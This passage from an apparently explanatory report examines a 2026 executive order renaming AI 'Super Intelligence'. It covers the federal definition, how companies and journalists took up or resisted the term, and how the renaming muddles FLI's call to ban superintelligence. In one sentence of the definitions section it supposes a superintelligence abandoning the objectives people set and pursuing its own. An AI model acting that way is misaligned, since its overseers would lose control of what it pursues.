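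Trump also hoped other countries would adopt his term, but he had no authority to make them. Axios reported that after Xi's visit to Washington, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries on 25 September and claimed that both sides had agreed to the name. Chinese officials said they valued Washington's use of the term, but in their own statement, covered by The Express Tribune, they called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Using different names let the two governments hold the talks without arguing over the term.

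### Defining it

For now, the government's term "Super Intelligence" means what "artificial intelligence" already meant in federal law. The order takes its definition from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* dates to 1 January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release. The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment, for objectives people define.

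A spam filter and a program that estimates house prices both meet this definition. Trump's reasons for the new name are about today's most advanced systems, but he has also given it to these much simpler ones. The definition might leave out the machine that campaigners fear most. If a superintelligence stopped pursuing the objectives people had set and chose its own, someone could argue that it was no longer Super Intelligence in the federal sense. A court would probably reject that argument because people had set the original objectives, but the drafters clearly weren't thinking about such a machine.

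The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to pass. He had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and list the changes that other statutes would need. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal. Neither Kratsios nor Trump seems to have announced one by early December, so it is not known whether Kratsios met the deadline or what, if anything, he proposed.

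Trump requires the definition to reflect the capabilities described at the start of the order, such as amplifying human ingenuity. That is closer to what Aguirre calls a tool than to superintelligence, since he objects that superintelligence would take power away from its users. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* quotes the White House as wanting a definition that reflects the "continuously advancing technological frontier". Taken literally, that would make Super Intelligence a relative term, like frontier AI.

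A new definition could change which research gets AI funding. Mondaq expects the proposal to affect laws that authorise research by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress replaced the broad definition with one that covered only highly creative general-purpose systems, a university team using a simple statistical program to predict hospital admissions might no longer qualify for money set aside for AI.

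However, Congress is unlikely to give Trump the definition he wants once Democrats take control in January. He could still change the meaning within the executive branch, because the order lets a later presidential action replace the borrowed definition.

Nobody currently controls the definition of superintelligence. OpenAI, Meta and FLI each define it for their own purposes, and Congress has defined AI but not superintelligence.

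### Getting others to repeat it

Trump has claimed wider use of his term than the evidence supports. In October he called it the name "virtually everyone else is using, or soon will be", and asked when the *Wall Street Journal* would switch (Reuters' *Trump says he will ban term artificial intelligence* (2026)). InternetUA's *Керівники технокомпаній підтримали пропозицію Трампа називати ШІ «суперінтелектом»* (2026), which summarises a Verge article, found that most people were still saying "AI".

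The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang & Other Trump Allies Adopt 'Super Intelligence'* noted that signing the accord did not commit companies to the new name. Their leaders made different choices. In *AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, the Korean journalist 문 (2026) compared the language of several companies' third-quarter results.

| Company | Language in autumn 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
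| SpaceX | SI replaces AI in its quarterly report; Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI | 문; The Free Press Journal |
| Tesla | Musk uses both terms on the earnings call | 문 |
| Salesforce | Chief executive Marc Benioff says AIForce will become SIForce | InternetUA |
| Nvidia | Chief executive Jensen Huang writes of "superintelligence" on X | The Free Press Journal |
| Meta | Zuckerberg promises personalised SI for everyone | 문 |
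| Microsoft | AI in its results, but eight mentions of SI in its shareholder letter | 문 |
| OpenAI | Altman rules out a new company name; Brockman says "artificial intelligence" in front of Trump | InfoCom |
| Amazon and Alphabet | AI in their results | 문 |

On 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". Benioff announced his change within hours. Trump named no penalty, but the timing suggests Benioff wanted to stay on good terms with him. The Verge interpreted the executives' behaviour in much the same way, according to InternetUA, which adds that Huang could lose a great deal by falling out with Trump.

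Zuckerberg, however, had been promising personal superintelligence for more than a year before Trump proposed a new name for AI. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* cites a CNBC report that Zuckerberg and Musk had replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on their earnings calls. But the one-word and two-word versions sound the same, so Zuckerberg may just have been repeating Meta's own slogan.

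Executives could also adopt Trump's word without accepting his policy. On 10 October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called for an "emergency brake" on the technology in a post that repeatedly called it superintelligence. Altman, by contrast, kept "AI" in OpenAI's name and still treated superintelligence as something beyond today's AI, though he said the company already talked a lot about superintelligence and would continue to do so.

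These examples come from a few weeks in one autumn, so they can't show how the word spread. To show that, a researcher would need to count its uses in the same companies' earnings calls, or the same newspapers, every year from 2023. Trump's order has made such a count harder to interpret, because a rise after September 2026 could mean that people were talking more about superintelligence or only that they had renamed AI. The researcher would have to read each use in context to tell which.

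Journalists have been harder to persuade than executives. On 28 November Trump complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream said "Artificial" "over and over again" (Hindustan Times, *‘Accuracy in language’*). The next day she still said "AI" in items about data centres, policing and medicine. She told a Republican senator that "the questions are still the same", whatever people call the technology.

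Several conservatives took her side. Brit Hume, also of Fox News, argued that Americans should be free to choose their own words. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, used the phrase "Artificial Intelligence" five times in one post. Refusing was perhaps easier for them than for Benioff or Huang because they had less business with the government.

Trump has some influence over news organisations. iDNES.cz's *Trump považuje za nepřítele každého, kdo nepoužívá termín superinteligence* noted that he had kept the Associated Press out of the White House after it refused to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. The agency didn't comply on AI either. Its report on Drager's email quoted the new term and otherwise used "AI".

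The columnist at Tom's Guide argued that readers who see the word "superintelligence" on a chatbot may think the system knows better than they do and check its answers less carefully. For this reason, journalists should make clear in headlines about a company's plans that superintelligence is still a goal.

Trump also said in his post about Bream that the SEC would soon make his term mandatory, but he didn't say for whom. The SEC had not announced such a rule by the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) explains what the SEC could try. The agency has some authority to define terms and to tell listed companies that a similar term would mislead investors. Its staff could also question companies that kept writing "AI" in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rulemaking, with an analysis of the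 costs to companies, and a company could challenge it in court as compelled speech.

The SEC would have trouble arguing that "AI" misleads investors. An investor who read that a lender used AI to assess loan applications would have a fair idea of what that meant. If the lender had to call the same software Super Intelligence, the investor might think it was far more advanced than it was.

### What happens to a call for prohibition

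To an official who has adopted the new terminology, FLI's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence sounds like a call to ban all AI.

Suppose a voter asks the Commerce Department to support a prohibition on superintelligence, and an official replies that the administration opposes any ban on Super Intelligence. Under the federal definition, the official has refused to ban spam filters, house-price estimates and diagnostic software, which the voter didn't want to ban. She can't tell whether anyone has considered the machine she was worried about. The official could have described that machine in a full sentence, but under the order, agencies have no short name for it.

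The distinction depends on a space and two capital letters, so it disappears when someone says the words aloud. It also disappeared when the Greek, Czech and Ukrainian news sites mentioned above translated Trump's term with their ordinary single word for superintelligence. In those languages, headlines about Trump promoting his new name and about FLI's proposed ban would use the same word for two very different things.

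David Krueger, an AI professor who founded the campaign group Evitable, objected on similar grounds. He said superintelligence means vastly superhuman AI, which would be very hard or impossible to control, The Free Press Journal reports. If people come to use the word for every chatbot, campaigners will have to explain that they mean something else before they can argue for a ban.

The renaming has little effect on the bills in Congress, because a court would apply the definition in the bill itself. It could affect polls more. If a pollster now repeated FLI's February 2026 question, which didn't define the term, some people might answer with the machine Bostrom described in mind and others with ChatGPT in mind.

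Opponents were already blurring the difference before Trump changed the name. Krishnan called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter in October 2025, when federal officials still used "AI" in the ordinary way. The new terminology makes that description easier to believe.

The name could also backfire on the administration. Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll found more opposition to superhuman AI than to weaker AI, so Trump may have given an unpopular technology the name of an even less popular one. Voters who hear the government promoting Super Intelligence might be more likely to believe FLI's warning that companies are close to building it. The conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz expected the issue to hurt Republicans, and called Trump's threat of an SEC mandate "the path to losing all 50 states".

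### Whether the confusion was intended

The timing is somewhat suspicious. Trump asked for new names 16 days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, and chose "super intelligence" the day before Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's headline about the bill used "superintelligence" a day after Trump promised to put nearly the same word in every government document. Trump also opposed slowing AI down, so he had a motive to make a ban look absurd.

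But the names he first suggested to his followers were "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme", which suggests that he was looking for a more flattering adjective, not planning to take over the campaigners' word. He did not include "Super Intelligence", which would have been the obvious option if he had wanted to confuse people about what Sanders and FLI were proposing to ban.

The reasons he gave afterwards fit that explanation. He complained that "artificial" sounded fake and said the technology was bigger than the internet. The order doesn't mention the Statement or any bill. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) treated the new label as an attempt to improve AI's image, as did Hindustan Times, which cited public anger about electricity prices and jobs.

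There is good evidence that Trump wanted to make AI more popular, but the case that he wanted to muddle the argument about a ban rests on timing and motive. The White House's drafts of the order could strengthen that case if they showed someone discussing the overlap. Kratsios's proposal might also help. In the order, Trump asks him how a new definition should relate to the existing legal definition of AI, but not how it should relate to what Bostrom, OpenAI and FLI mean by superintelligence. If Kratsios addressed that anyway, it would at least show that the administration knew the word was already in use with another meaning.
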